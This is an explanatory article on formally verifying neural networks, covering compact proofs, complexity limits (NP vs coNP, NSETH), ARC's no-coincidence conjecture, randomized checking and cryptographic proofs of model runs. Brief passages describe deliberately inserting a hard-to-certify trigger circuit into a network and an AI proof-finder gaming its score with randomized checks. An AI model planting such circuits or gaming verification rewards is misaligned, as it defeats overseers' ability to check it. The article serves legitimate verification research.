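Even a network that stores a random truth table can have such a proof. Suppose the network has one neuron for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Each neuron counts how many of the 24 input bits match its stored pattern, subtracts 23 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 if all 24 bits match and 0 otherwise. The neuron then multiplies this result by the answer stored for its pattern, and the network adds up the products.

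Each neuron has 26 weights, so the network has about 436 million, and running it on every input takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. A checker can instead go through the neurons once, confirming that each has the right form and comparing its stored answer with the correct one, which takes roughly 436 million operations. The proof is about 16.8 million times shorter than brute force, even though the function has no pattern, because the network stores the answers in a regular way.

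Other networks have a short description but no obvious short proof. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC points out that a short program and a random seed determine everything about AlphaZero, because it had no training data. The program only has to contain the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. But this description doesn't prove that AlphaZero wins any particular share of its games, and rerunning the program would take as much computation as the original training. The researcher suggests that useful evidence about such a network might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

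### What a checker can't learn from outputs

A checker that has access only to a network's outputs must query every input to certify that the network never fails. If it skips one, another network could give the same answers on every other input and fail on the skipped one. The checker would get identical outputs from both networks, so it can't accept the good one without also accepting the bad one.

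Adding one neuron to any ReLU network with 1,000 input bits is enough to build the bad network. The neuron responds to a single input, and with a large enough output weight it can change the answer on that input and no other. This takes 1,002 extra weights, a negligible number in a network with billions, and creates one failure among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

A checker that knows more about the network may need far fewer queries. In the example with 100 switches, each switch adds its own weight to a total. If the checker knows this and can see the totals, it can query the setting with every switch off and the 100 settings with one switch on. These 101 queries reveal every weight. But in general, the checker has to look at the weights to learn that the network has this form.

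### A logic puzzle inside a network

Looking at the weights doesn't always help either. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed this by turning logic puzzles called 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and solving it means deciding whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

The network has one input for each variable, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, it computes

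y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each q is one of the variables, or 1 minus the variable if the clause has a "not" in front of it. If all three are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so it returns 0 and y is 1. The network adds up the y values, so with m clauses its output reaches m on exactly those inputs that solve the puzzle. The claim "the output stays below m on every input" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

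Katz and colleagues also wanted to allow inputs that take any value between 0 and 1, which requires an extra part that rules out the values in the middle. The expression they give for it, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), is zero throughout the middle, so their condition on it doesn't exclude those values. Subtracting x − max(0, 2x − 1) from the output for each variable fixes this. That expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between, so the output stays below m unless every input is exactly 0 or 1.

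If the claim is false, one input disproves it, and anyone can check that input with one forward pass. A true claim has no equally simple certificate. If every true claim of this kind had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network (no faster than a fixed power of it), then every unsolvable puzzle would have a short proof that it is unsolvable. We could convert the puzzle into a network and use the network's proof.

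NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers do. If every true claim about a ReLU network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, and most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they are right, some networks meet their specifications on every input but have no short proof of it.

Randomly generated puzzles are a natural place to look for such networks. Suppose we draw 1,800 random clauses on 300 variables. A given setting of the variables makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2³⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁸⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴. The output of the corresponding network therefore almost certainly never reaches 1,800. The network has about 9,000 nonzero weights, roughly as many as a Max-of-4 network.

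But "almost certainly" is a probability over random draws, and a proof for the puzzle we drew has to exclude all 2³⁰⁰ settings. In *refuting NCP*, a page of informal notes, awestover recalls that proofs for random puzzles like these usually have to be exponentially long, though some other kind of proof might be shorter. A checker could confirm the lookup table above neuron by neuron because its layout was regular, but a random puzzle has no comparable structure.

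Making the network narrower doesn't remove the difficulty. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that 3-SAT still reduces to verifying narrow ReLU networks with only one input number. The base-4 digits of that number encode the truth values of all the variables, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131. The network's output is also a single number, with one digit per clause, and it is zero only if every clause is true. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) uses a similar folding to fit many variables into one coordinate.

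Deciding whether two systems agree on every input is also hard. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, proved that for circuits this is as hard as any problem in coNP, even if every step of the circuits can be undone. Researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a simplified network always gives the same answers as the original.

Explaining a single answer can also be hard, depending on the question. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU neurons corresponds to a region of the input space in which the network is linear. The method in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) explains why a network gave an answer by examining one region, which takes about one linear program (a standard optimization problem) per neuron. To explain why the network didn't give another answer, the method searches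 neighboring regions until it finds that answer. In the worst case, the number of regions it searches grows like 2ⁿ for n neurons, though a better method might avoid this.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that, for idealized systems whose parts can hold infinitely many different values, no program can decide in every case whether a given part ever becomes active. But real networks have finite precision and finitely many inputs, so running every input always gives an answer eventually.

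### How long the proofs might have to be

If NP and coNP differ, proof length must sometimes grow faster than any polynomial, but the proofs could still be much shorter than a brute-force search. For example, a proof for a puzzle with n variables might take 2^√n steps, which is only about 160,000 for 300 variables.

A stronger conjecture, the nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis (NSETH), rules this out for some puzzles. It builds on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which is roughly that no algorithm for logic puzzles does better than trying all 2ⁿ settings (*Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, 2022). NSETH, which Marco Carmosino and colleagues proposed in 2016, extends SETH to solvers that are given the best possible proof and only have to check it.

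*Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem for even norms!* (2022) gives the exact statement of NSETH. For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no nondeterministic algorithm can recognize, within 2^(n(1−ε)) steps, all the formulas that join groups of at most k conditions with "or" and hold for every setting of their n variables. Such a formula is the negation of an unsolvable puzzle with at most k conditions per clause, and the ReLU expression above handles clauses of any length. NSETH therefore implies that some true claims about networks with n binary inputs need nearly 2ⁿ steps to check, whatever proof comes with them.

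Since N is 2ⁿ here, this excludes the largest savings, in which a checker reads the weights without going through the inputs. It doesn't exclude a proof of about N + P operations, which would be about P times shorter than the brute-force proof when N is much larger than P. But nobody could carry out such a proof for 2³⁰⁰ inputs.

Nobody has proved or disproved NSETH. *Polynomial formulations as a barrier for reduction-based hardness proofs* (2022) notes that a disproof would establish a new lower bound on the size of the circuits needed for certain functions, and such bounds are notoriously difficult to prove. Carmosino and colleagues found that a supplied proof speeds up some other problems, including 3-SUM, which asks whether three numbers from a list add up to zero. NSETH also assumes a checker that makes no random choices, and randomized and interactive proofs avoid some of the limits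 it implies.

Both conjectures describe what happens as networks grow without bound, so they don't identify any particular network that lacks a short proof. Any true claim about a fixed network has a short proof in some sound formal system, such as one that includes the claim as an axiom.

### Which trained networks are hard?

In practice, verifying a trained network can take far less work than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Their program tries both states of a neuron only when it can't rule one out another way. Doing this for about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

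One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The program proved this for 42 networks with 52,080 case splits, about 1,240 per network, and took about 11 minutes for each. The record of such a search is a certificate, because it lists cases that together cover every input, with a reason for each. But some searches ran out of time, including four of the 45 attempts on another property. The claims also covered only limited regions of the inputs. For small networks, the team could prove a claim about all inputs at once, that small changes to the input never matter much, but it could not do this for larger networks.

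In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader argued that most of a language model's good performance comes from "a truly vast amount of knowledge" and asked whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation. The reply was that ARC expects its explanations to contain regularities such as "Obama" usually following "Barack". A certificate for the facts a network has memorized would be roughly as long as the facts themselves. The weights already have to store those facts, so this is compatible with a model-sized proof. However, the certificate also has to show that the other facts don't interfere with the one a given input calls up. This is easy to check for the lookup table above, but a trained network may store many facts in the same neurons, which could make it harder.

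Short certificates are least likely to exist for circuits that scramble their inputs, as cryptographic hash functions do. Suppose a network misbehaves only if a scrambling function G, applied to part of its input, produces one particular string a. G takes n bits and returns slightly more than n, so it never produces most of the strings of its output length. For n = 1,000 and an output length of 1,011 bits, G can produce at most one string in 2,048. If a is picked at random, the network is almost certainly safe on every input.

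Some networks may have no short certificate. *Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (2026) shows that, if demi-bit generators exist, then for some circuit G almost every claim of the form "G never outputs a" lacks a short proof in any standard proof system. The assumption is close to the conclusion, since it means that even a checker given hints can't certify more than a tiny share of strings as missing from G's outputs. But it is related to well-studied ideas about pseudorandomness, which gives some independent reason to accept it. Ordinary training may rarely produce such circuits, but someone could insert one into a network on purpose.

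Deliberate scrambling doesn't always destroy a certificate. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. The ARC researcher who discussed AlphaZero warns that analyzing network weights disguised this way would be hopeless in the worst case. But the original program, a proof about it, and the random choices made during the rewriting could still form a short certificate, because a checker could repeat the rewriting and confirm that it produces the same weights. Someone who saw only the finished weights would have no practical way to find this certificate, which is one reason ARC wants to monitor networks while they train.

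Networks that generalize, meaning they do well on inputs they never saw in training, seem more likely to have short certificates. The Max-of-4 networks saw only 2.3% of the inputs in training and answer almost all of them correctly, so their weights must contain some pattern that extends beyond the examples. *Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) argues that applying simple logical rules repeatedly in a fully connected architecture gives an exponential bias toward simple functions, and suggests that this may explain why neural networks favor simple solutions. This supports the idea that trained networks tend to compute functions with short descriptions. But a function with a short description can still be computed by weights that are hard to check, as the leftovers in Max-of-4 show on a small scale.

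### The no-coincidence conjecture

Some researchers think that surprising behavior always has a short explanation, even if it isn't a proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said informally that if an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman of ARC, presents the idea as a precise conjecture about circuits, which ARC had formulated in 2023.

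The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always produce different outputs. A circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a random circuit never turned an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of its inputs, each output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of having none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For general n, the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits do have this property for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

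Neyman conjectures that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time and receives a circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

In other words, every circuit with the property has some structure that can be described by a short string, and most random circuits have no such structure. Neyman suspects that this string need not be much longer than the circuit. For a neural network, that would mean a certificate about the size of the model.

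### Why 99% instead of 100%

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC doesn't believe. Jacob Hilton, at ARC, explained that V's task is much easier if it can accept some circuits that lack the property. V then only has to detect that a circuit is non-random in a way that could give it the property. For example, it could accept any circuit whose mix of gates is unusual.

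V can be wrong about a particular circuit. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. There are only 2ⁿ ways to fill in the scrambled part of an input that ends in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. So we expect about one such case, and the chance of having none, and therefore having the property, is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits that have the property. It presumably can't distinguish them from the other 63%, so it will accept those too. The advice is therefore evidence that a circuit has the property but doesn't guarantee it.

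ARC's first version of the conjecture concerned circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it partly because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs. A small sample would almost never reveal a violation of property P, because a typical random circuit violates P on only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs.

One commenter sketched a version for transformers that may have a similar weakness. In this version, every transformer that predicts a certain kind of text well on average has a short advice string that can be used to show this, while 99% of transformers have no such string. But the advice might only have to name one long text that the transformer predicts well, because a transformer with random weights would probably do badly on all long texts of that kind. The conjecture would then be true, but we would learn nothing from it about the transformer's weights.

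### Evidence and objections since 2025

Neyman reported that ARC had experimented with small circuits that have the property and found their structure obvious on inspection. He gave no figures and acknowledged that the pattern might not hold in larger circuits.

Hilton described a simpler setting in which ARC has also proved a no-coincidence statement. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of 1%. The graph will have about 3 million connections and about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. If a large graph of this kind has far more triangles than expected by chance (well over 10 million in this example), there is a short piece of advice that demonstrates it. A verifier can check the advice in time proportional to the number of connections, and random graphs almost never have such advice.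 Hilton considers the reason for this relatively uninteresting, and ARC moved to circuits because they allow more varied structure.

Several commenters think the principle is false. One pointed out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and that many facts about simple programs seem to be true for no reason beyond the computation itself. Hilton replied that the principle doesn't cover ordinary luck. If something happens 1% of the time, we should expect about ten cases among 1,024 possibilities, and none of those needs a reason. Property P, however, is so unlikely that we shouldn't expect luck to produce even one example among all circuits of a given size. This answers the objection about ordinary facts, but the claim that no large circuit has the property for a reason too complicated to state briefly is still an intuition.

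A counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits that have the property but need advice of more than polynomial length, and it would be hard to exhibit. Another commenter noticed that if somebody proved that every circuit in such a family has the property, the proof, with minor changes, could serve as short advice for each circuit. Neyman agreed that this rules out explicit counterexamples, but a disproof could still show that counterexamples exist without identifying any.

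In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), a reader showed that, under an extra assumption, the 99% can be raised as close to 100% as desired for circuits that lack the property. The verifier's running time may grow exponentially as the remaining share shrinks. Hilton found the stronger version plausible but didn't see why the extra assumption should be true. The reader leans toward thinking the original conjecture is false, and notes that a disproof would also imply that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem.

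Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. He also says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

ARC has not worked directly on the conjecture for some time. In 2025 it turned to a more specific goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of finding a more efficient way to estimate what networks do than running them on random inputs. It still needs a way to find structure in trained networks and use it. In his overview of ARC's work, the researcher who discussed AlphaZero says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of this problem, and that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

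## What does it cost to find the proof, and how cheap can checking become?

The proof lengths in the earlier sections don't include the work of finding a proof, even a short one. Some proofs take more computation to find than running every input would. Checking can become much faster than in the Max-of-4 proofs if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error.

### Hints

A proof can contain hints, which are numbers that take work to find but that the checker can use without repeating that work. The singular value decomposition of the QK table is one example. Finding the column and row that best approximate the 64 × 64 table takes on the order of 64 × 32², or about 65,000, operations, and algorithms of this kind usually need several times that. Gross and colleagues count only the work of confirming these hints.

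The checker doesn't need to verify that the pieces are the best ones, because any table equals a column times a row plus some leftover, whichever column and row we choose. A poor choice gives a larger leftover and a looser bound, but the bound is still true.

Gross told Filan that people don't normally count the hours they spend studying a network, so he doesn't count the computation that goes into a hint either. That computation can be large. For example, searching for the gaps used in the sub-cubic proof takes longer than brute force.

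The crosscoder proof needs the largest hint, a list of feature strengths for every token in the dataset. The finder produces it by running the network on every data point, recording the internal values and passing them through the encoder, the half of the crosscoder that turns internal values into features. Gross called this "extremely expensive" and thought a version based on sampling could take less computation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* takes the list as given because recording the encoder's arithmetic would make the proof too long.

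The encoder for their small story-writing model reads 17 lists of 768 values and has 1,536 features, so it makes about 20 million multiplications per token. The model's four layers need roughly 28 million, if the MLP layers have the usual width. A proof that included the encoder's work could hardly be shorter than brute force. Checking the encoder's answer takes much less work. About 20 features are active on a typical token, so rebuilding one list of 768 values from them takes about 15,000 multiplications.

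But a finder who has the whole list has already run the network on every data point and can read off its exact loss, so this proof can't save the finder any computation.

### When it is fair to ignore the search

Suppose a company searches for a proof once and several customers each want to check the result themselves. The search takes as much compute as one brute-force run, and each check takes a twentieth of that, as in the best case for crosscoders. With ten customers, the search and checks together take 1.5 times the compute of one brute-force run, compared with 10 times if each customer ran brute force. With two customers, the totals are 1.1 and 2 times.

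This only helps if the customers don't trust the company, because otherwise the company could run the inputs once and tell them the answer. Ignoring the computation spent on the search is also reasonable when whoever finds the proof has far more computing power than whoever checks it, or when the proof is a test of how well somebody understands the network.

Ignoring the compute spent on the search is misleading for someone who works alone and wants to know how accurate a network is. For Max-of-4, that person is better off running every input, which takes about a minute. If there are too many inputs to run, a search that takes as much compute as brute force would also be too long to finish. The cubic proof avoids this problem because it has no hints, and its program works directly from the weights.

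A hint is also specific to one set of weights, so a developer who keeps training a network has to search for a new hint after each update, although the general argument Q still applies.

### Confirming a matrix product without redoing it

Much of the computation in a compact proof is matrix multiplication. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices again.

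Suppose someone claims that A times B equals C, where all three are n × n matrices. The checker picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of these three products multiplies a matrix by a single list, so the test takes about 3n² multiplications, while recomputing A times B in the ordinary way takes n³.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the supplied table has 51 in place of 50. If r is (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). The supplied table times r is (41, 94), so the checker rejects it. But if r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the checker misses the error.

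With a random list of zeros and ones, the test misses a wrong table at most half the time. This is because each wrong entry in C is multiplied by one number in r, and once the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value of that number can make the two sides agree in that row. If the checker picks each number from a billion possibilities instead of two, the chance of missing an error falls to at most one in a billion.

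Freivalds' test would help with the OV table, which all of the sub-cubic proofs for Max-of-4 multiply out in full. Leaving aside the small position terms, the table is a product of four matrices, and computing it takes about 262,000 multiplications. If the certificate includes the finished table, the checker reads each weight and each table entry once. This takes 6,144 multiplications for the four matrices and 4,096 for the table, about 26 times fewer in total.

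The finder could also supply the product of the leftovers in the QK table. The checker could then confirm it with about 10,000 multiplications and read off the true maximum, instead of assuming a far larger worst case. This should recover most of the accuracy lost when the checker doesn't multiply the leftovers out, which lowers the bound from 67.5% to 31.6%.

The result would no longer be a formal proof, because there is a small chance that the table is wrong. Freivalds' test also checks for exact equality, which floating-point rounding can break. The network would have to use whole-number arithmetic, or the checker would have to accept small differences and bound their effect.

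Filan suggested a simpler method to Gross, computing a few randomly chosen entries of the product and checking whether they are small. Gross thought this was a great approach and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with him. He was mainly unsure how to combine the estimates, because different paths through the network share some of the same matrices. Unlike Freivalds' test, sampling entries is also likely to miss a single bad one. If one entry out of 4,096 is dangerously large, a checker that looks at 50 of them will miss it about 99% of the time. The advantage of sampling is that nobody has to compute the whole product first.

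### Checking every run of a network at once

Freivalds' test can also check a whole brute-force computation. Running a layer with a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights on a million inputs takes 10¹² multiplications. If the certificate lists the layer's input and output values for all million inputs, as two tables with a million rows and 1,000 columns each, the checker can confirm that the second table equals the first times the weights using about 2 billion multiplications. Checking each ReLU requires looking at one number before it and one after, which adds another billion steps. In total, the check takes about 330 times less work than running the layer.

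Repeating this for each layer checks the whole network. The full check takes roughly as many operations as there are weights, plus a few for each internal value on each input. In a transformer, the method saves less work in the attention layers. Both tables they multiply depend on the text, so the checker has to test each text separately.

This works for any weights, including random ones, and checking the proof reveals nothing about how the network works. Producing the lists requires running the network on every input, so finding the proof takes as much computation as brute force.

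### Williams's batch evaluation

The certificate above lists every internal value. In *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, Williams (2016) found a much shorter kind of certificate for certain computations. Merlin is the traditional name for a powerful but untrustworthy prover, and Arthur is the checker, who can make random choices.

The method applies to arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications. Suppose a circuit has s operations and each input consists of n numbers. Computing its output on K inputs by running it K times takes K × s steps. Because the circuit only adds and multiplies, its output is a polynomial in those n numbers. We call the polynomial's degree d.

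A very small case shows how the method works. The circuit multiplies two numbers, and we want its output on (1, 2) and on (3, 5). We label these inputs t = 0 and t = 1. The formula 1 + 2t gives the first number of each pair, and 2 + 3t gives the second. Putting these formulas through the circuit gives

(1 + 2t) × (2 + 3t) = 2 + 7t + 6t²

The polynomial 2 + 7t + 6t² equals 2 at t = 0 and 15 at t = 1, which are the two answers. The prover sends the coefficients 2, 7 and 6. The checker picks a random t, say 10, and runs the circuit once, on the numbers 21 and 32. The result is 672, which matches 2 + 70 + 600, so the checker accepts the polynomial and computes both answers from it.

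A prover who wanted to falsely claim that the second answer is 16 might send 2 + 8t + 6t². At t = 10 this gives 682, so the checker rejects it. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. If the checker draws t at random from a billion possibilities, the chance that it accepts a false polynomial is at most two in a billion.

With K inputs, the polynomial has degree at most d × K, and the checker draws t from a set large enough that a polynomial of this degree is very unlikely to fool it. Williams does the arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, so the numbers can't grow without limit. The work comes to about

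K × (n + d) + s

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The K × n term is for reading the inputs and fitting the formulas through them, and the K × d term is for reading the answers off the prover's polynomial. The circuit runs only once, which accounts for s.

This has the N + P form that Gross set as the target for a good explanation. The logarithmic factors can be large in practice, but for a circuit with 10¹¹ operations, 1,000 input numbers and a degree of 1,000, the formula gives about a million times fewer steps than running a million inputs.

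Williams's method reaches the target without any understanding of the circuit. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding, but they studied proofs that leave no chance of error. When a checker can use randomness, a short check is no longer evidence that anyone understands the network.

The prover also does more work than brute force. The direct way to find the polynomial is to run the circuit at about d × K values of t, which is d times the number of inputs.

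### Why the degree gets too high

The K × d term is negligible only if d is much smaller than s, and in a deep network it usually isn't. If a network squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU, each layer doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2^L. The table assumes 10¹¹ operations per run, 1,000 input numbers and a very large number of inputs, and it ignores logarithmic factors.

| Layers | Degree | Saving over running every input |
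|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 97 million times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 million times |
| 20 | about 1 million | 95,000 times |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 93 times |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | none |

ReLU is worse because it isn't a polynomial over ordinary numbers. Every function on a finite field is a polynomial, but ReLU's has a high degree. In arithmetic modulo 257, which is just large enough for 8-bit numbers, ReLU sends 129 of the 257 values to zero, so its polynomial has a degree of at least 129. Three successive layers already give a degree of about 2 million, and real networks need numbers larger than 8 bits. Softmax involves division and exponentials, which cause similar problems.

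Shallow networks with squared activations could use Williams's method directly. For other networks, the checker can go layer by layer, which keeps the polynomial degree low but requires the internal values again.

### Counting over all 2ⁿ inputs

So far, the checking time still depends on the number of inputs. Williams also has a version for claims about every input of n bits, such as the sum of a circuit's outputs over all 2ⁿ inputs. He splits the n bits into two halves and builds a larger circuit that reads only the first half and adds up the results for every setting of the second half. This circuit has about 2^(n/2) × s operations, and the checker needs its output on each of the 2^(n/2) settings of the first half. Batch evaluation checks these outputs in roughly 2^(n/2) steps, multiplied by factors that depend on the circuit.

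For the 24 bits of a Max-of-4 input, 2^(n/2) is 4,096 instead of 16.8 million. For the logic puzzle with 300 variables, it is 2^150, which is still impractically large.

The result disproved a conjecture that a checker with coins can't do much better than trying all 2ⁿ settings. It didn't disprove NSETH, the version for checkers without coins. Trying every possible outcome of the coin tosses doesn't disprove NSETH either, because there are about 2^(n/2) outcomes and each takes about 2^(n/2) steps, for a total of about 2ⁿ. Williams traced the difference to the simple task of deciding whether two circuits with a single variable compute the same polynomial. For polynomials of degree n, this takes about n steps with coins and about n² without them. A proof system without coins that needed only n^1.999 steps would refute NSETH.

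### Sumcheck

Checking becomes faster still when the prover and checker exchange more messages. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, checks a sum over all 2ⁿ settings of n bits in n rounds.

For example, the formula "x or y" is true for three of the four settings of x and y. As a polynomial it is x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The prover claims that the sum of this polynomial over all four settings is 3.

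1. The prover adds up the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as a variable. This gives x + 1. The checker confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5. The sum over y should now be 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The prover sends the polynomial with x = 5, which is 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The last polynomial gives −23, and the original formula gives 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the checker accepts.

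If the prover had claimed 4, its first polynomial would have to be false, such as 2x + 1. At x = 5 this gives 11, while the true sum is 6, so the prover would have to defend another false sum in the next round. In the last round, the verifier compares the prover's value with the formula itself and catches the lie, unless one of the random numbers was a point where the false and true polynomials agree. The real protocol works modulo a large prime, which makes such a coincidence very unlikely.

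The checker has little to do for the random puzzle with 300 variables and 1,800 clauses. Each variable appears in 18 clauses on average, so the prover sends about 5,700 coefficients over 300 rounds, and the checker evaluates the formula once. A laptop could do the checking in well under a second and establish that the puzzle has no solution, with a negligible chance of error.

But nobody can compute the prover's first message, which is a sum over 2²⁹⁹ settings. With a single message from the prover, the checker would need about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, and Williams shows that five rounds reduce this to about 2⁵⁰. The prover's work stays exponential however many rounds there are.

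Short dialogues like this are consistent with the belief that some true claims about networks have no short proofs. The checker is convinced partly because the prover couldn't predict the random numbers, but someone who reads the transcript later can't rule out that the prover knew them in advance.

We can also write a network's arithmetic in this form by adding a variable for each intermediate bit. The count stays the same because the input determines those bits. But in the direct version, each added variable doubles the number of terms the prover has to sum.

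### Cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly

Sumcheck becomes practical when the sum is over the steps of one computation instead of over all possible inputs. Numbering the steps of a computation with 10¹¹ steps takes only 37 bits. The prover then adds up about as many terms as there are steps, and the checker needs about 37 rounds per sum. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum developed a layer-by-layer protocol of this kind in 2008.

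Modern systems add two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that fixes the network's weights without revealing them, so the checker doesn't have to read them. The second is a hash function, whose output on the prover's messages so far replaces the checker's coin tosses. The prover can't choose this output, the checker doesn't have to send anything, and anyone can check the finished certificate.

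The certificates are tiny, but producing them takes a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, took under 15 minutes to certify one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. The certificate took up less than 200 kilobytes, while the weights would take up 13 gigabytes at one byte each. zkGPT, a system from 2025, can certify a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model, in under 25 seconds.

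At 15 minutes per run, certifying a model's answers to a million test questions would take one machine 28 years. The model could answer the questions in a small fraction of that time. These systems are meant for cases where a checker can't run the model, for instance because its owner keeps the weights secret.

The guarantee is also weaker than a formal proof. False statements have certificates that the checker would accept, and the security depends on the assumption that nobody has enough computing power to find one. The guarantee covers only the inputs that somebody ran, so a certificate for 200 test questions shows only that the committed model gave those 200 answers.

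### Can AI systems do the searching?

Devising proofs by hand is slow, and Gross and colleagues chose such a simple task partly because any verification project requires a large fixed amount of work. The crosscoder method automates part of this work, and each training run took less than three hours on a single GPU.

In an early 2025 interview with Filan, Gross expected AI systems to take over much of the work of writing proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant that rejects any invalid step. Gross predicted gold for 2025, and in July of that year both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-level scores.

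He thought proofs about software were easier for AI than Olympiad problems, because software proofs are long and tedious but seldom need a clever idea. In his experience, the best models could already write them if they had similar examples to follow and could read the proof assistant's error messages. The remaining obstacles were mostly engineering. There is less training data for proof assistants than for ordinary programming languages, and even a small error makes a proof invalid.

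Checking was another obstacle, because proof assistants can take far longer than the length of a proof suggests. Gross's doctoral thesis includes a case that would have taken over 4,000 millennia. He blamed the software for nearly all of that time, and estimated that at most two engineers had ever worked on the speed of Coq, a proof assistant about 40 years old. Formal verification has typically needed 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so proving something about the 30 million lines of Linux could take billions of lines. AI makes these lines easier to write, but the proof assistant still has to check them.

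Proofs about networks are structured differently. Q is ordinary mathematics, which AI provers are getting good at, and a computer produces the trace of C mechanically. The difficult part is deciding what C should compute, which requires discovering how a particular set of weights works. Success at mathematics competitions is only indirect evidence that AI systems can do this.

Gross wants to train AI systems to find proofs, scoring them on the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound. OpenAI had earlier used one language model to describe the neurons in another, but Gross pointed out that it's hard to know how far to trust such descriptions. A proof is safer to reward, because a system that misunderstands the network gets a loose bound, and a proof assistant rejects an invalid argument. The rules would have to exclude checkers that use randomness, because otherwise a system could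 score well with Freivalds' test or Williams's polynomials without explaining anything about the network.

Filan worried that he might read such a proof and feel no wiser. Gross agreed this could happen but thought a very short proof would at least show that an explanation exists, which would then only need translating into terms a person can follow.

If the goal is a guarantee rather than understanding, Gross would prefer not to start with the network. He suggested having an AI system write an ordinary program for the task and proving things about that program, which takes less computation to run and is easier to reason about. Filan objected that important systems still rely on people, such as pilots and air-traffic controllers, partly because nobody has managed to write programs that do those jobs well enough. Gross granted that some high-stakes tasks may need a messy system. In that case,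 he would simplify the network, work out the principles it uses, and have an AI system write a new version that follows them and is easier to prove things about.

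## When does testing a random sample do as well as a proof?

Someone who accepts a small chance of error can run the network on randomly chosen inputs and count its mistakes instead of using a proof. This often takes less computation than checking even a short proof, but whether it is good enough depends on what they want to guarantee.

### Three guarantees

A claim that a network rarely or never fails can take one of these forms:

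- Worst-case: no input that the claim covers makes the network fail.
- Average-case: at most a stated share of the inputs makes it fail, and somebody has proved this.
- Sampled: at most a stated share makes it fail, and random tests support this with a stated confidence.

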